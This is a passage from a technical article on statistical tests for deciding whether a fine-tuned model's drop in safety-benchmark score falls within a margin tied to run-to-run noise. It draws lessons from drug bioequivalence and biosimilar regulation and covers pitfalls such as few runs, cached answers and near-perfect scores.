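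In the running example with k = 2, the margin is 1.6 points and the upper bound on the drop is 1.56, so the candidate passes the simple test. The combined bound gives a different answer:

U = 0.9 − 1.6 + √(0.66² + 0.43²) ≈ +0.09

The candidate narrowly fails, because the data don't rule out a true drop of more than 2σ. If the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, it would pass with 13 runs of each model, or with 40 runs of the baseline and 10 of the candidate. The second option may suit a developer that plans to test several candidates under the same conditions.

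With ten runs and k = 2, an unchanged model passes about 97% of the time at any level of noise, compared with 38% for the baseline under the fixed margin of 0.5 points. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 16 runs with k = 1, 9 with k = 1.5 and 6 with k = 2. These counts are two or three higher than the planning formula gives.

Wang (2019), in *Equivalence Test for the Means of Two Normal Distributions*, provides free software for a related test by Weng and colleagues. This test adds a term to the variance of the drop to account for uncertainty in the margin, and estimates both models' standard deviations assuming the true drop equals the margin. In the example, the test statistic for a drop is about 1.5, below the 1.645 needed to pass. The software also includes the simple test, with a warning that it may not control false passes well.

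### The noncentral t test

If both models have the same σ, the developer can run an exact test by dividing the observed drop by its standard error, as in an ordinary t-test. The result follows the usual t-distribution if the true drop is zero, and a *noncentral* t-distribution if the true drop is kσ. With n runs per model, the noncentral distribution is centred roughly on k × √(n / 2), which is about 4.5 for ten runs and k = 2.

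In the running example, the observed value is 0.9 / 0.38, or 2.4. A true drop of 2σ would produce a value this low only about 2.3% of the time, so the candidate passes. The same method gives a 95% upper bound of 1.83σ on the drop.

The verdict differs from the previous one mainly because this test estimates σ from all 20 runs rather than only the baseline's ten. This makes the estimate more precise, but the candidate's scores varied more than the baseline's, which raises the estimate to 0.85 points and widens the margin from 1.6 to 1.7 points. If the candidate's standard deviation had been 1.6, the margin would have grown to 2.5.

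A model with more variable scores shouldn't be allowed a larger drop, and Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning often makes scores more variable. The noncentral test is therefore a poor choice for fine-tuned models unless the developer has good evidence that the standard deviations are equal. The developer must also choose the test in advance, because the choice here decides whether the candidate passes.

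### Simpler alternatives

The developer can avoid the problem by measuring the noise in a separate pilot. It runs the baseline ten times, calculates 2 × s, and writes "1.6 points" into the test plan. It then collects fresh runs of both models for the test. The margin doesn't depend on the test data, so Campbell's objection no longer applies and the ordinary fixed-margin test works. If the fresh runs gave the same results as in the running example, the candidate would pass.

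However, the guarantee now applies to a drop of 1.6 points, not 2σ. If the true σ were 0.58, 1.6 points would be about 2.8σ, and every later test would use a margin that was too wide because the pilot happened to overestimate σ. The developer could also be tempted to repeat the pilot until it produced a generous margin, so the plan should fix the number of pilot runs.

In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) recommend reporting the upper bound itself instead of testing against a margin. They argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively and that a guarantee tied to an arbitrary margin has little value, whereas decision-makers can translate the upper bound into a limit on their losses. In the running example, the bound of 1.56 points means at most 15,600 extra unsafe answers per million requests, with 95% confidence,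 if real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts. A pass or fail at a fixed margin is more useful only if the loss depends only on which side of the margin the true drop is on.

Critics object that the reported bound is by construction a margin that the data would pass, so it can't confirm anything. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound should be judged by how useful it is for later decisions. Their case for publishing it is strong, because readers can then apply their own limits. But a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs a limit, fixed in advance, to compare the bound with. A bound can also be too wide to help. One replication in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* could rule out only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more, a result the researchers treat as inconclusive.

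### A test for changes in behaviour

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) also set a tolerance from how much a baseline differs from itself. Their test is meant for a company that keeps fine-tuning a model or a regulator that wants to know whether a model has changed since it was certified. It needs only the models' answers.

The test sends each prompt to both models and uses an automated scorer to rate each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. It then treats the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts to give the two models' scores different values. After each new prompt, the test multiplies the gambler's wealth by:

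(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the baseline's score, b′ is the current model's score and ε is the tolerance. If the models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average and the gambler can't expect to make money. If they differ, the network can learn to exploit the difference and the wealth tends to grow. The division by e^ε acts as a tax on every bet, so the gambler can expect to profit only if the difference is larger than ε.

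The test raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20. If the true difference is no larger than ε, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, even if the auditor checks after every prompt. An ordinary t-test doesn't have this guarantee when the auditor checks repeatedly.

The difference here is a distance between the two models' whole distributions of scores, so it can detect a change in the spread of toxicity even if the average stays the same. It is the largest gap between the two models' average values of φ that any permitted network could produce.

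Richter and colleagues chose the tolerance by comparing the baseline, Llama 3 8B, with itself under different conditions. For toxicity, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and also changed the maximum length and the range of words the model could choose from. This gave a distance of 0.0038. For translation, they compared simple prompts with prompts that included worked examples and got 0.0072. They used each distance as the tolerance, without a multiplier.

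This is related to a variance-based margin, but it couldn't use plain repeat runs to set the tolerance. Two runs that differ only in their random seed come from the same distribution, so the true distance between them is zero and any measured distance is sampling error. A tolerance based on that error would shrink as the auditor collected more data, like a margin based on the standard error. The researchers did compare runs with different seeds, but to check for false alarms (which stayed below 5%) and to study how the estimated distance changes with more data.

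The tolerance therefore depends on a judgement about which changes of settings are harmless. Richter and colleagues picked sampling settings that were realistic but different enough to change the model's behaviour somewhat, and more extreme settings would probably have given a larger tolerance. The measured distance also depends on the amount of data. For two of the altered models, it kept rising until the researchers had used every available prompt.

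At a tolerance of 0.0038, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in each of 24 repeats. It flagged them less often as the researchers raised the tolerance towards 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less. The test detects changes in behaviour whether or not they are for the worse. In the translation experiment, it nearly always flagged a different model after only 100 samples, although that model translated better.

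The lack of an alarm doesn't show that a model is safe enough. The null hypothesis is that the difference is within the tolerance, so an auditor who collects too little data will usually see no alarm. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents after an update, has the same limitation because it reports a regression only if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a fixed minimum. Both methods suit monitoring better than approval, and Richter and colleagues describe theirs as a screening tool to use before a full evaluation. Approval requires the reverse null hypothesis, that the difference exceeds the tolerance. Koobs and Koning test this hypothesis with the same betting mathematics, including versions that allow repeated checking.

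### The procedure step by step

1. **Define a run.** Fix the prompts, wording, sampling settings, judge and model versions. If a provider doesn't offer a stable version, record the dates of the runs, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises. State whether the claim will cover only these prompts or harmful requests in general.

2. **Fix the rule.** Choose k, the floor, the cap and the confidence level before anyone tests the candidate. Base the cap on the largest drop that would be acceptable on a benchmark with no noise, and write down the reasons.

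3. **Choose the test.** Use the combined bound if the margin is k times the true σ. Use a fixed-margin test if a separate pilot will set the margin in points. Set the 2.5% level for the floor and the variance-based margin if passing either is enough.

4. **Plan the number of runs.** Start with 2 × (2.49 / k)² and add at least three runs of each model. If a small true drop is likely, subtract it from k, in units of σ, before using the formula. Check separately that there are enough runs to test the cap.

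5. **Run both models under the same conditions.** Alternate between them on the same equipment, and save the verdict for every prompt in every run.

6. **Check the noise.** Compare s with the value that the individual verdicts predict. If s is much larger, something changed between runs, and the developer should find the cause before using s to set a margin.

7. **Calculate the results.** Work out the observed drop, its upper bound u, the lower limit ℓ for σ, and the combined bound U. If the claim covers harmful requests in general, u must include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

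8. **Apply the rule.** The candidate passes if u is below the cap and either U is below zero or u is below the floor, using the confidence level set for each test. In the running example, with a floor of 0.5 and a cap of 2, the candidate meets the cap but fails both of the other conditions, so the developer rejects it.

9. **Don't add runs until the candidate passes.** Each extra look at the data is another chance of a false pass. If the result is too close to call, plan a larger test and analyse only the new runs, or use a method designed for repeated checking from the start.

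10. **Report enough for others to check.** Give both models' averages and standard deviations, the number of runs, k, the floor, the cap, the margin in points, and the bounds u and U. Report the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and say when the rule was fixed. Publish the verdicts for each prompt where it is safe to do so.

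## What happened when drug regulators tied margins to variability?

The longest record of variance-based margins in use comes from generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines. A copy can contain the same dose of the same ingredient and still deliver a different amount to the blood. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace public concern about this to the early 1970s. A British company had changed how it made digoxin, a heart drug, and unintentionally raised the amount patients absorbed. Manufacturers must now also test their own products after some changes, much as a developer retests a model after an update.

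In a typical *bioequivalence* study, healthy volunteers take the copy and the original on separate occasions, and researchers measure the drug in their blood over the following hours to compare total exposure and peak level. The copy passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average to the original's lies between 80% and 125%. This is an equivalence test with a fixed margin. Statisticians analyse the logarithms of the measurements, which puts both limits the same distance, 0.223, from zero. According to FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the limits generally rest on a clinical judgement that a product outside them should not reach the market.

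The fixed limits are hard to meet for a *highly variable drug*, whose blood level varies by 30% or more when the same person takes the same product again. Suppose the variation is 50% and 24 people take each product once. Even if the two observed averages were identical, the confidence interval would run from about 79% to 126%, so the original product would fail a comparison with itself. Schall and Endrenyi note that a study of such a drug can need 100 volunteers or more.

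### Letting the limits widen

Regulators responded by letting the limits widen with the original drug's variability. To measure this variability, researchers give each volunteer the original at least twice and calculate the *within-subject standard deviation* of the logarithms. This corresponds to a model's run-to-run standard deviation.

If the estimate is below 0.294, which is equivalent to 30% variation, the US rule uses the ordinary limits. Otherwise the copy has to show that:

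(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ_W² < (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²

Here μ_T and μ_R are the true average log levels of the copy and the original, and σ_W is the original's true within-subject standard deviation. Taking square roots gives a variance-based margin: the true difference must be smaller than 0.893 × σ_W. The constant 0.25 is the standard deviation at which the scaled limits equal 80% and 125%. The rule applies to both total exposure and peak level, and the observed ratio must also lie between 80% and 125%.

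The European rule sets the limits at exp(±0.760 × s), where s is the estimated standard deviation. At 30% variation the limits are exactly 80% and 125%, and they widen smoothly from there until variation reaches 50%. The rule covers only the peak level and has the same condition on the observed ratio. *Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence*, the documentation for a statistics package, lists the World Health Organization, Australia, Brazil and Russia among those that recommend the same approach.

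| Variation of the original within a person | US scaled limits | European limits for peak level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 77–130% | 80–125% |
| 40% | 71–141% | 75–134% |
| 50% | 66–152% | 70–143% |
| 60% | 61–164% | 70–143% |

The US limits jump from 80–125% to 77–130% at the switch because the rule starts scaling at 0.294 rather than 0.25.

Both multipliers are small compared with those in earlier sections. With a baseline standard deviation of 0.8 points, a safety benchmark's margin would be 0.71 or 0.61 points, less than half of the 1.6 points that k = 2 allows. The observed drop of 0.9 points would exceed both margins.

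The choice of rule can decide whether a product passes. *Pimobendan oral solution is bioequivalent to pimobendan chewable tablets in beagle dogs* (Kuhlmann and Markert, 2025) compared liquid and tablet forms of a heart drug for dogs made by the researchers' employer. Twenty-four beagles took each form twice. The standard deviation of total exposure with the tablets was 0.417, which gives scaled limits of about 69% and 145%. The liquid delivered 85% as much drug as the tablets and passed the US scaled test.

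It failed the ordinary test. The paper gives an interval of 72% to 95% for the drug's exposure. That interval is centred on the ratio for the main breakdown product, but the drug's own interval would probably also have extended below 80%. The breakdown product, which is also active, failed even the scaled test on total exposure. Kuhlmann and Markert based their conclusion on the drug itself and supported it with a second study, in which the two forms had similar effects on the hearts of six dogs.

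### Random limits and false passes

The two rules treat uncertainty about σ_W differently. The US test, which scales the difference between the products, calculates a 95% upper bound for (μ_T − μ_R)² − 0.797 × σ_W², where 0.797 is the square of the multiplier. The copy passes if the bound is zero or lower. This bound allows for error in both the difference and the standard deviation, and is a squared version of the combined bound for model scores in the previous section.

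The European rule instead calculates the limits from the estimate s, then compares the ordinary confidence interval with them as if they had been fixed in advance. Paixão, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Proposed Approach for the Determination of the Bioequivalence Acceptance*, point out that such limits are random variables, so the usual pair of one-sided tests is not strictly correct. Campbell objects to margins based on an estimated standard deviation for the same reason.

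The US rule still has part of the problem, because the estimated standard deviation determines which test applies. *Highly Variable Drugs and Type I Error* (Schütz, 2024) explains that a study misclassifies a drug when the observed variability and the true variability fall on opposite sides of the cutoff between tests.

Suppose the original's true standard deviation is almost exactly 0.294 and the copy's true ratio is 125%. The copy should pass no more than 5% of the time. But in nearly half of studies, the estimated standard deviation will be above the switch, so the wider limits will apply. If 24 volunteers take each product twice and both products are equally variable, a rough calculation gives a false pass rate of about 13% under the US rule and about 8% under the European rule, which has no jump.

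Published simulations have found similar problems. Paixão and colleagues cite false pass rates of up to 16% for scaled rules, depending on the multiplier, the position of the switch and whether the limits jump at that point. In an early simulation that Labes posted (*‘alpha’ of scaled ABE?*, 2013), the US false pass rate was too high only near 30% variation, while the European rate stayed above 5% until variation reached 45%. *Critical Remarks on Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence* (Schütz, Labes and Wolfsegger, 2022) compared the methods that regulators recommend and found that all can produce too many false passes.

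One remedy is to smooth the rule. Suárez, Millapán and colleagues studied limits that follow an S-shaped curve, with no sharp corner where the widening begins. The original version had fewer false passes than the European rule, but still too many. Another remedy is a stricter significance level. Labes and Schütz published a correction of this kind in 2016, but according to Schütz's posts in the online discussion *Inflation type one error*, the US regulator didn't change its method in response.

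In the same discussion, someone asked whether regulators had ever approved a drug because of an inflated error rate and later withdrawn it. Schütz knew of no such case. This is only slightly reassuring, because the errors mainly affect copies close to the limit, and doctors would find it hard to notice that a patient was absorbing a quarter more of a drug whose level already fluctuates by 30%.

The condition on the observed ratio limits the damage but doesn't control the error rate, because a copy whose true ratio is 125% will meet it about half the time. Paixão and colleagues say regulators adopted the condition mainly for "political" reasons, because the public might lose confidence in generics if regulators approved copies that looked very different from the original.

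### Tighter limits for dangerous drugs

A drug has a *narrow therapeutic index* if a small change in dose can make the treatment fail or cause serious side effects. The European Union requires a copy of such a drug to stay within 90.00–111.11% of the original, instead of the usual 80–125%, however variable the original is.

The US rule requires the copy to pass two tests, one with the ordinary limits of 80–125% and one with limits scaled to the original's variability. If the original gives very consistent blood levels, the scaled limits are tighter than the ordinary ones. If it is more variable, the scaled limits widen, but the copy must still meet the ordinary ones, so scaling can make the rule stricter but never more lenient.

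Under the US draft, the copy also can't be much more variable than the original. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's standard deviation to the original's must be below 2.5. In the running example the ratio is 1.1 and the upper end is about 2.0, so the candidate model would pass. If its standard deviation were 1.6 instead of 0.9, the upper end would be about 3.6 and it would fail.

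Paixão and colleagues, who include staff of the European Medicines Agency, tested a proposal to tie the European limits to variability as well. The limits would stay at 90.00–111.11% for original drugs with up to 13.93% variation, then widen to 80–125% at 30% variation. Testing drugs that are both dangerous and variable would then take fewer volunteers. In the simulations, the false pass rate peaked at just under 7%, near the point where the limits start to widen.

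The proposal would also let larger differences through. With 90 volunteers and an original that varied by more than 30%, a copy that differed by 12.5% would pass about 70% of the time. Paixão and colleagues argue that such a difference shouldn't matter clinically, because patients who take the original already experience large swings without harm. That argument depends on knowing that patients tolerate the swings. It also treats a lasting change in the average as no worse than a fluctuation that may reverse with the next dose.

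The simulations also included an extra condition that the observed ratio must lie within 90.00–111.11%. In large studies of variable drugs, a copy that differed from the original by 10% passed about 50% of the time with this condition, compared with over 95% without it. When the difference was larger, adding volunteers could reduce the chance of passing, because a more precise study is less likely to put the observed ratio inside the limits by luck. But the condition didn't lower the highest false pass rate.

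A later version, *A Two-Way Proposal for the Determination of Bioequivalence* (2024), removed the lower cut-off, so the limits could become narrower than 90.00–111.11% for very consistent drugs. The false-pass rate stayed below 6%, and lowering the significance level from 5% to 4.2% brought it below 5% in every simulated case.

### The 1.5-standard-deviation margin for biosimilars

Some medicines, including many antibodies, come from living cells. Production lots of such a medicine differ, and another company can make only a close copy, called a *biosimilar*. In September 2017 the FDA issued draft guidance on comparing a biosimilar with the original in the laboratory, before most of the testing in patients.

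The draft sorted measurements into three tiers. For those most relevant to how the drug works, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in averages had to lie within ±1.5 times the standard deviation of the original's lots. Less critical measurements had to fall within a *quality range*, an interval around the original's average whose width was also a multiple of its standard deviation. For the least critical ones, a visual comparison was enough.

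Lee, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of analytical similarity between trastuzumab biosimilar CT-P6 and reference product*, applied this scheme to their company's copy of the cancer drug Herceptin. The two measurements they put in the top tier were how well the drug stops cancer cells from multiplying and how well it helps immune cells kill them. Potencies are percentages of a laboratory standard.

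| Measurement | Original from | Standard deviation between lots | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping cell growth | Europe | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Stopping cell growth | US | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Helping immune cells kill | Europe | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Helping immune cells kill | US | 11.6 | 17.4 |

Lee and colleagues ranked both activities as having a very high clinical impact, but the margins for immune killing were at least twice as wide because its results varied more. The copy passed on immune killing with an average 8 points higher than American Herceptin's. It would almost certainly have failed if it had differed from American Herceptin by 8 points on the growth measurement.

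A very consistent original caused the opposite problem. Deamidation, a small chemical change, affected an average of 9.0% of the molecules at one site in the copy, compared with 8.8% in European Herceptin and 9.8% in American Herceptin. Lee and colleagues required 90% of the copy's results to fall within three standard deviations of the original's average. All of them fell inside the European range, but only 55.6% fell inside the American one. One reason is that the American lots varied only a third as much as the European lots, which made their range much narrower. Lee and colleagues considered the few differences they found too small to affect patients.

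The margin also depended on a standard deviation estimated from a few lots, which is as imprecise as one estimated from a few runs. Wu and colleagues warn that lots from the same source may be too alike, which would make the original look less variable than it is. They suggest that the multiplier may then need to be larger, though testing lots from more sources would address the cause.

A developer could also raise its chance of passing by testing more lots of the original without testing more of its own. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the true averages differed by half a standard deviation. The copy passed about 70% of the time with ten lots of each product, and more than 80% of the time when the number of original lots was raised to 50. They recommend using at most one and a half times as many lots of the original as of the copy, to prevent a copy with a large difference from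 passing this way.

The FDA withdrew the draft on 21 June 2018. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Withdraws Draft Guidance Regarding Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity* (2018) reports that the agency had received nineteen public comments, which raised concerns about the cost of development, including the number of lots and the statistical methods. The FDA said it would consider the scientific and regulatory issues further. The withdrawal shows that the rule was contested and hard to apply, but it isn't evidence that the rule was unsafe, since the FDA didn't say that the margin had let through a bad product.

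The FDA issued a replacement draft in May 2019. It recommends testing at least ten lots of the original, with expiry dates that span several years, and at least six to ten lots of the copy (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Replaces Withdrawn Biosimilar Guidance With New One on Quality-Related Considerations*). The draft relies on quality ranges instead of the equivalence test.

Quality ranges are simpler, but they still depend on the original's variability and aren't necessarily stricter. With the range that Lee and colleagues used, a copy as variable as the original could have a true average 1.7 standard deviations from the original's and still have 90% of its lots inside the range. If the copy were more consistent than the original, its average could be almost three standard deviations away. A quality range also doesn't limit the chance of a false pass the way an equivalence test does.

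### Rules still differ between countries

Fernandes, van Oudtshoorn and colleagues (2024) surveyed regulators in *The bioequivalence study design recommendations for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* and found that regulators' criteria for highly variable and narrow-therapeutic-index drugs still differed. The same bioequivalence study can therefore support approval in one country and rejection in another.

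The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings regulators and drug companies together to write common guidelines, is working on one called M13C. Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025), in *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline*, say that work began in February 2025 and estimate that a draft will be ready in June 2027. The preceding guideline in the series took about 17 months from public draft to adoption on 4 August 2026. At the same pace, M13C would be final in late 2028.

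Meanwhile, the FDA has kept its own approach. Its final statistical guidance, published on 28 May 2026, includes the scaled methods for both highly variable drugs and drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, according to FDA (2026).

### Which lessons apply to model scores?

The main justification for wider drug limits doesn't apply to AI safety scores. Schall and Endrenyi observe that most highly variable drugs have a wide therapeutic index, meaning that they are safe and effective over a broad range of doses. They argue that if this is true of a particular drug, wider limits should be clinically acceptable. The evidence of safety is the wide therapeutic index rather than the variability itself. A noisy safety benchmark comes with no comparable evidence that a larger drop would be harmless. Its noise may come from borderline prompts or an inconsistent judge, and neither shows how much harm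 the extra unsafe answers would do.

The practical case for widening the margin is also weaker for AI safety scores. A drug company can't make people absorb a medicine more consistently, and each extra measurement means giving a volunteer the drug and taking blood. A developer can usually rerun a benchmark and pay only for computing and judging, so adding runs is often a reasonable alternative.

Regulators' way of choosing the multiplier is worth copying. The US multiplier of 0.893 is a limit that doctors had already accepted, divided by a reference level of variability. A developer with good reasons to tolerate a 1-point drop on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.8 could divide 1 by 0.8 and use the resulting multiplier of 1.25 on similar benchmarks. That multiplier would be only as good as the judgement about the 1-point drop, and the developer would have to show that the other benchmarks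 measure failures of similar seriousness.

For prompts about weapons or suicide, the US rule for narrow-therapeutic-index drugs is the better model. Its 80–125% test works like a cap on the variance-based margin. An AI developer would base its own cap on harm. Comparing the upper confidence bound on the score drop with that cap would also give more protection than the drug regulators' condition on the observed ratio, which ignores uncertainty.

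The FDA's 2022 draft has another useful criterion, *population bioequivalence*, mainly for laboratory tests of products such as nasal sprays. It counts extra variability against the copy:

((μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_T² − σ_R²) / max(σ_R², 0.01) < 2.089

Here σ_T and σ_R are the standard deviations of the copy and the original, again on a log scale, and the 0.01 is a floor. A developer would have to choose its own floor and limit, but the structure suits fine-tuned models, whose scores often become more variable. In the running example, where variability is well above any sensible floor, the left-hand side is about 1.5. If the candidate's standard deviation were 1.6 instead of 0.9, the left-hand side would rise to 4.3 and the candidate would fail by a wide margin. Under the noncentral t test, the same increase would have given the candidate a larger allowance.

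## When does a variance-based margin become unreliable?

A variance-based margin depends on having enough baseline runs to estimate σ, scores that roughly follow a bell curve, and independent runs. If any of these conditions fails, the margin can be far too wide or too narrow. The problem is usually visible in the results for individual runs and prompts, but not in the final pass or fail.

### Too few runs

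GraphPad's *Confidence interval of a standard deviation* gives the usual formula for how far the true σ may lie from the estimate s. The table applies this formula to the running example, where 2 × s is 1.6 points, and also shows the chance that the estimated margin is badly wrong.

| Baseline runs | 95% interval for σ | Range for the true 2σ | Chance the margin is at least 25% too wide | Chance it is at least 25% too narrow |
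| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 × s | 0.8 to 10.1 points | 21% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 × s | 1.0 to 4.6 points | 18% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 × s | 1.1 to 2.9 points | 12% | 17% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 × s | 1.3 to 2.2 points | 3% | 3% |

A margin can reject good candidates if it is too narrow or accept bad ones if it is too wide. In the running example, treating s as exact raises the false-pass rate at the boundary from 5% to roughly 8%, according to a normal approximation.

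Three runs are common in practice. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a tool that blocks the release of a language-model application if its test results cross set thresholds. In one robustness check, a score for finding relevant documents averaged 0.53 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08. By the table, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.50, so the measured value would be a poor basis for a margin.

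More runs help, but the developer can also estimate σ much more precisely from its existing runs by using the individual verdicts instead of the total scores. The estimate for each prompt is rough, but the errors largely average out over 400 prompts. For a baseline like the one in the example, three runs would typically give σ to within about 5% this way, compared with nearly 50% from the three total scores alone. Reaching 5% with total scores would take more than 100 runs.

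This shortcut misses anything that shifts many answers at once, such as a change to the server between runs. Such shifts are visible only in the total scores, and three runs are too few to detect them reliably. Ten runs are a more sensible minimum, even for a developer that uses the shortcut.

### Runs that hardly vary

Some software saves a model's answers and returns the saved copy when it receives the same prompt again. Ten runs then produce the same score, so s and the margin are both zero. Reusing one random seed for every run can have the same effect. With a margin of zero, even a candidate identical to the baseline would fail, because its drop of zero isn't smaller than the margin.

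At temperature zero, s is usually small but not zero, and a small s can be harder to notice than an s of zero. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 8B a second time with the same command, its total score barely moved, but 1.3% of the verdicts changed. When they used an older type of chip, one chip instead of eight, or different software to run the model, 2.4% to 2.8% of the verdicts changed. In theory, none of these hardware or software changes should affect the answers.

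These benchmarks measured general abilities. At the same rates on a 400-prompt safety benchmark, plain reruns would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the margin at k = 2 would be 0.8 points. Switching to the older chips would also typically shift the score by 0.6 points, up or down, and more runs wouldn't remove that shift. With ten runs on each type of chip, an unchanged model would fail about one time in five. The shifts may be larger for models that reason at length before they answer. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which the accuracy of such models moved by up to 9% after supposedly harmless changes.

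The developer should turn off saved answers, use a new seed for every run, and test at the temperature users will have. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can also bias them. In another version of Miller's true/false test, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. The model averages 67% at a temperature of 1 but 75% at zero, because at zero it always gives its more probable answer.

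If users will run the model at temperature zero, the margin needs a floor large enough to cover harmless shifts in the score. If that floor would allow too much harm, the benchmark needs more prompts. Quadrupling the number of similar prompts would halve the typical shift from changing chips.

### One bad run

The intervals in the table assume that scores follow a bell curve. The documentation for *size.ci.sd*, a function for planning how precisely to estimate a standard deviation, warns that the intervals can be highly inaccurate if scores don't. A single bad run is enough to make the intervals this inaccurate.

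Suppose the judge's server fails during one of the baseline's ten runs, and the software counts 20 missing verdicts as unsafe. That run scores 5 points below the average of the other nine. If those nine have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard deviation of all ten is 1.75, and the margin at k = 2 grows from 1.6 to 3.5 points. The bad run also lowers the baseline's average by half a point, so an observed drop of 0.9 points shrinks to 0.4.

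Both effects favour the candidate. It had narrowly failed the test that allows for uncertainty in the drop and the margin, with a combined bound of +0.09. The bound is now about −1.65, so it passes easily. A candidate with the same spread but an average of 92.5% would also pass, although its rate of unsafe answers is 1.5 times the baseline's usual 5%. A cap of 2 points would stop the second candidate but not the first.

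The fault is easy to detect because, if answers are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed about 1.1 points at this average. The estimate from individual verdicts would also rise only to about 0.9 points, far below 1.75.

The developer should write down in advance what counts as a technical fault, such as missing verdicts or answers cut short, and repeat any run that has one. A low score alone doesn't justify repeating a run. The same rule has to cover both the baseline and the candidate, since a developer hoping to release the candidate has more reason to investigate its bad runs than the baseline's.

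One bad run barely changes the median distance of the runs' scores from their median, so this is a more robust measure of spread than the standard deviation. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes the two match when scores follow a bell curve. But with ten runs it is only about as precise as an ordinary standard deviation from four, and it would hide real instability if the model does occasionally have a very bad run.

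### Scores close to 100%

When a model almost never fails, the spread of its scores depends on a few prompts. Suppose a baseline always answers 398 of 400 prompts safely and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other two safely. It averages 99.75%, and every run scores 99.5%, 99.75% or 100%. Three runs have a 16% chance of all scoring the same, which would make s zero.

The usual confidence interval for a score can also be unreliable. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating averages of many independent results as if they followed a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval's width shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right, which wrongly suggests certainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

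That figure is an average over models at all accuracy levels, and coverage can be worse near 100%. A model that is truly 99.5% safe has a 13% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 400 prompts. The interval then has no width and misses the true value. These misses, along with a few in the other direction, reduce coverage to about 86%.

Standard software, including the *evalci* library by Chandrahas, offers two better intervals. The *Wilson score interval* contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, using a standard error calculated separately for each rate. The *exact interval* uses the probability of each possible number of failures instead of a bell curve. The table shows 95% intervals for the true rate of unsafe answers after one run.

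| Unsafe answers out of 400 | Usual interval | Wilson score interval | Exact interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 0.92% |
| 2 | −0.2% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| 20 | 2.9% to 7.1% | 3.3% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 7.6% |

The choice between the Wilson and exact intervals matters little for the baseline in the running example, which fails about 20 prompts per run. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. That extra caution may be welcome in a safety decision, since the exact interval, unlike the Wilson, guarantees its stated coverage.

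When there are no failures, the **rule of three** gives a quick upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is q, the chance of no failures in N independent prompts is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives q of about 3/N. A perfect score on 400 prompts is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.75%, or 7,500 unsafe answers per million similar requests.

Ten perfect runs would lower the limit to 0.075% for these 400 prompts, but the limit for harmful requests in general would stay at 0.75%, because there may be requests that the model fails every time and that the benchmark happens not to include.

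Results for separate categories of harm are much less certain. SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts per category, and a perfect score on ten prompts allows a failure rate of up to 26%. (The rule of three would give 30%, but it is inaccurate for so few prompts.)

When comparing two models that rarely fail, the developer should use methods that work with small counts, such as the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. The simplest version treats the two models' answers as unrelated. The developer first assumes that every failure rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with each model's results and simulates the difference between the two rates. Their paired version takes into account that both models answered the same prompts, which can give narrower intervals.

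None of these methods makes a margin of k times s reliable. If a baseline fails only one or two prompts per run, a floor will usually determine the margin, so the developer might as well use a fixed margin and focus on justifying it. Harder prompts would also help, as long as they resemble real requests.

### A candidate that varies more than the baseline

Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often have more variable scores than the models they came from. The extra variability doesn't affect a margin that depends only on the baseline, but it makes the drop harder to measure. If the candidate's standard deviation were 1.6 points instead of 0.9, the upper bound on the drop would rise from 1.56 to 1.90 points. To restore the original standard error, the developer would need about 32 candidate runs instead of ten.

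A more serious problem arises if the developer uses the version of the t-test that assumes equal standard deviations. Suppose the developer has 40 runs of the baseline and ten of a candidate whose scores have twice the standard deviation. The test combines the two standard deviations into one, giving more weight to the steadier baseline because it has more runs. The standard error comes out about a third too small, and the chance of a false pass at a fixed margin rises from 5% to about 13%. Welch's version of the test, which the running example uses, avoids this problem by keeping the two standard deviations separate.

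Differences in variability can also matter to safety when the averages are equal. Take the three hypothetical models from earlier, which all average 95% on 400 prompts:

| How the model fails | Prompts with at least one unsafe answer in ten tries |
| --- | --- |
| Always fails the same 20 prompts | 20 |
| Fails 40 prompts half of the time | About 40 |
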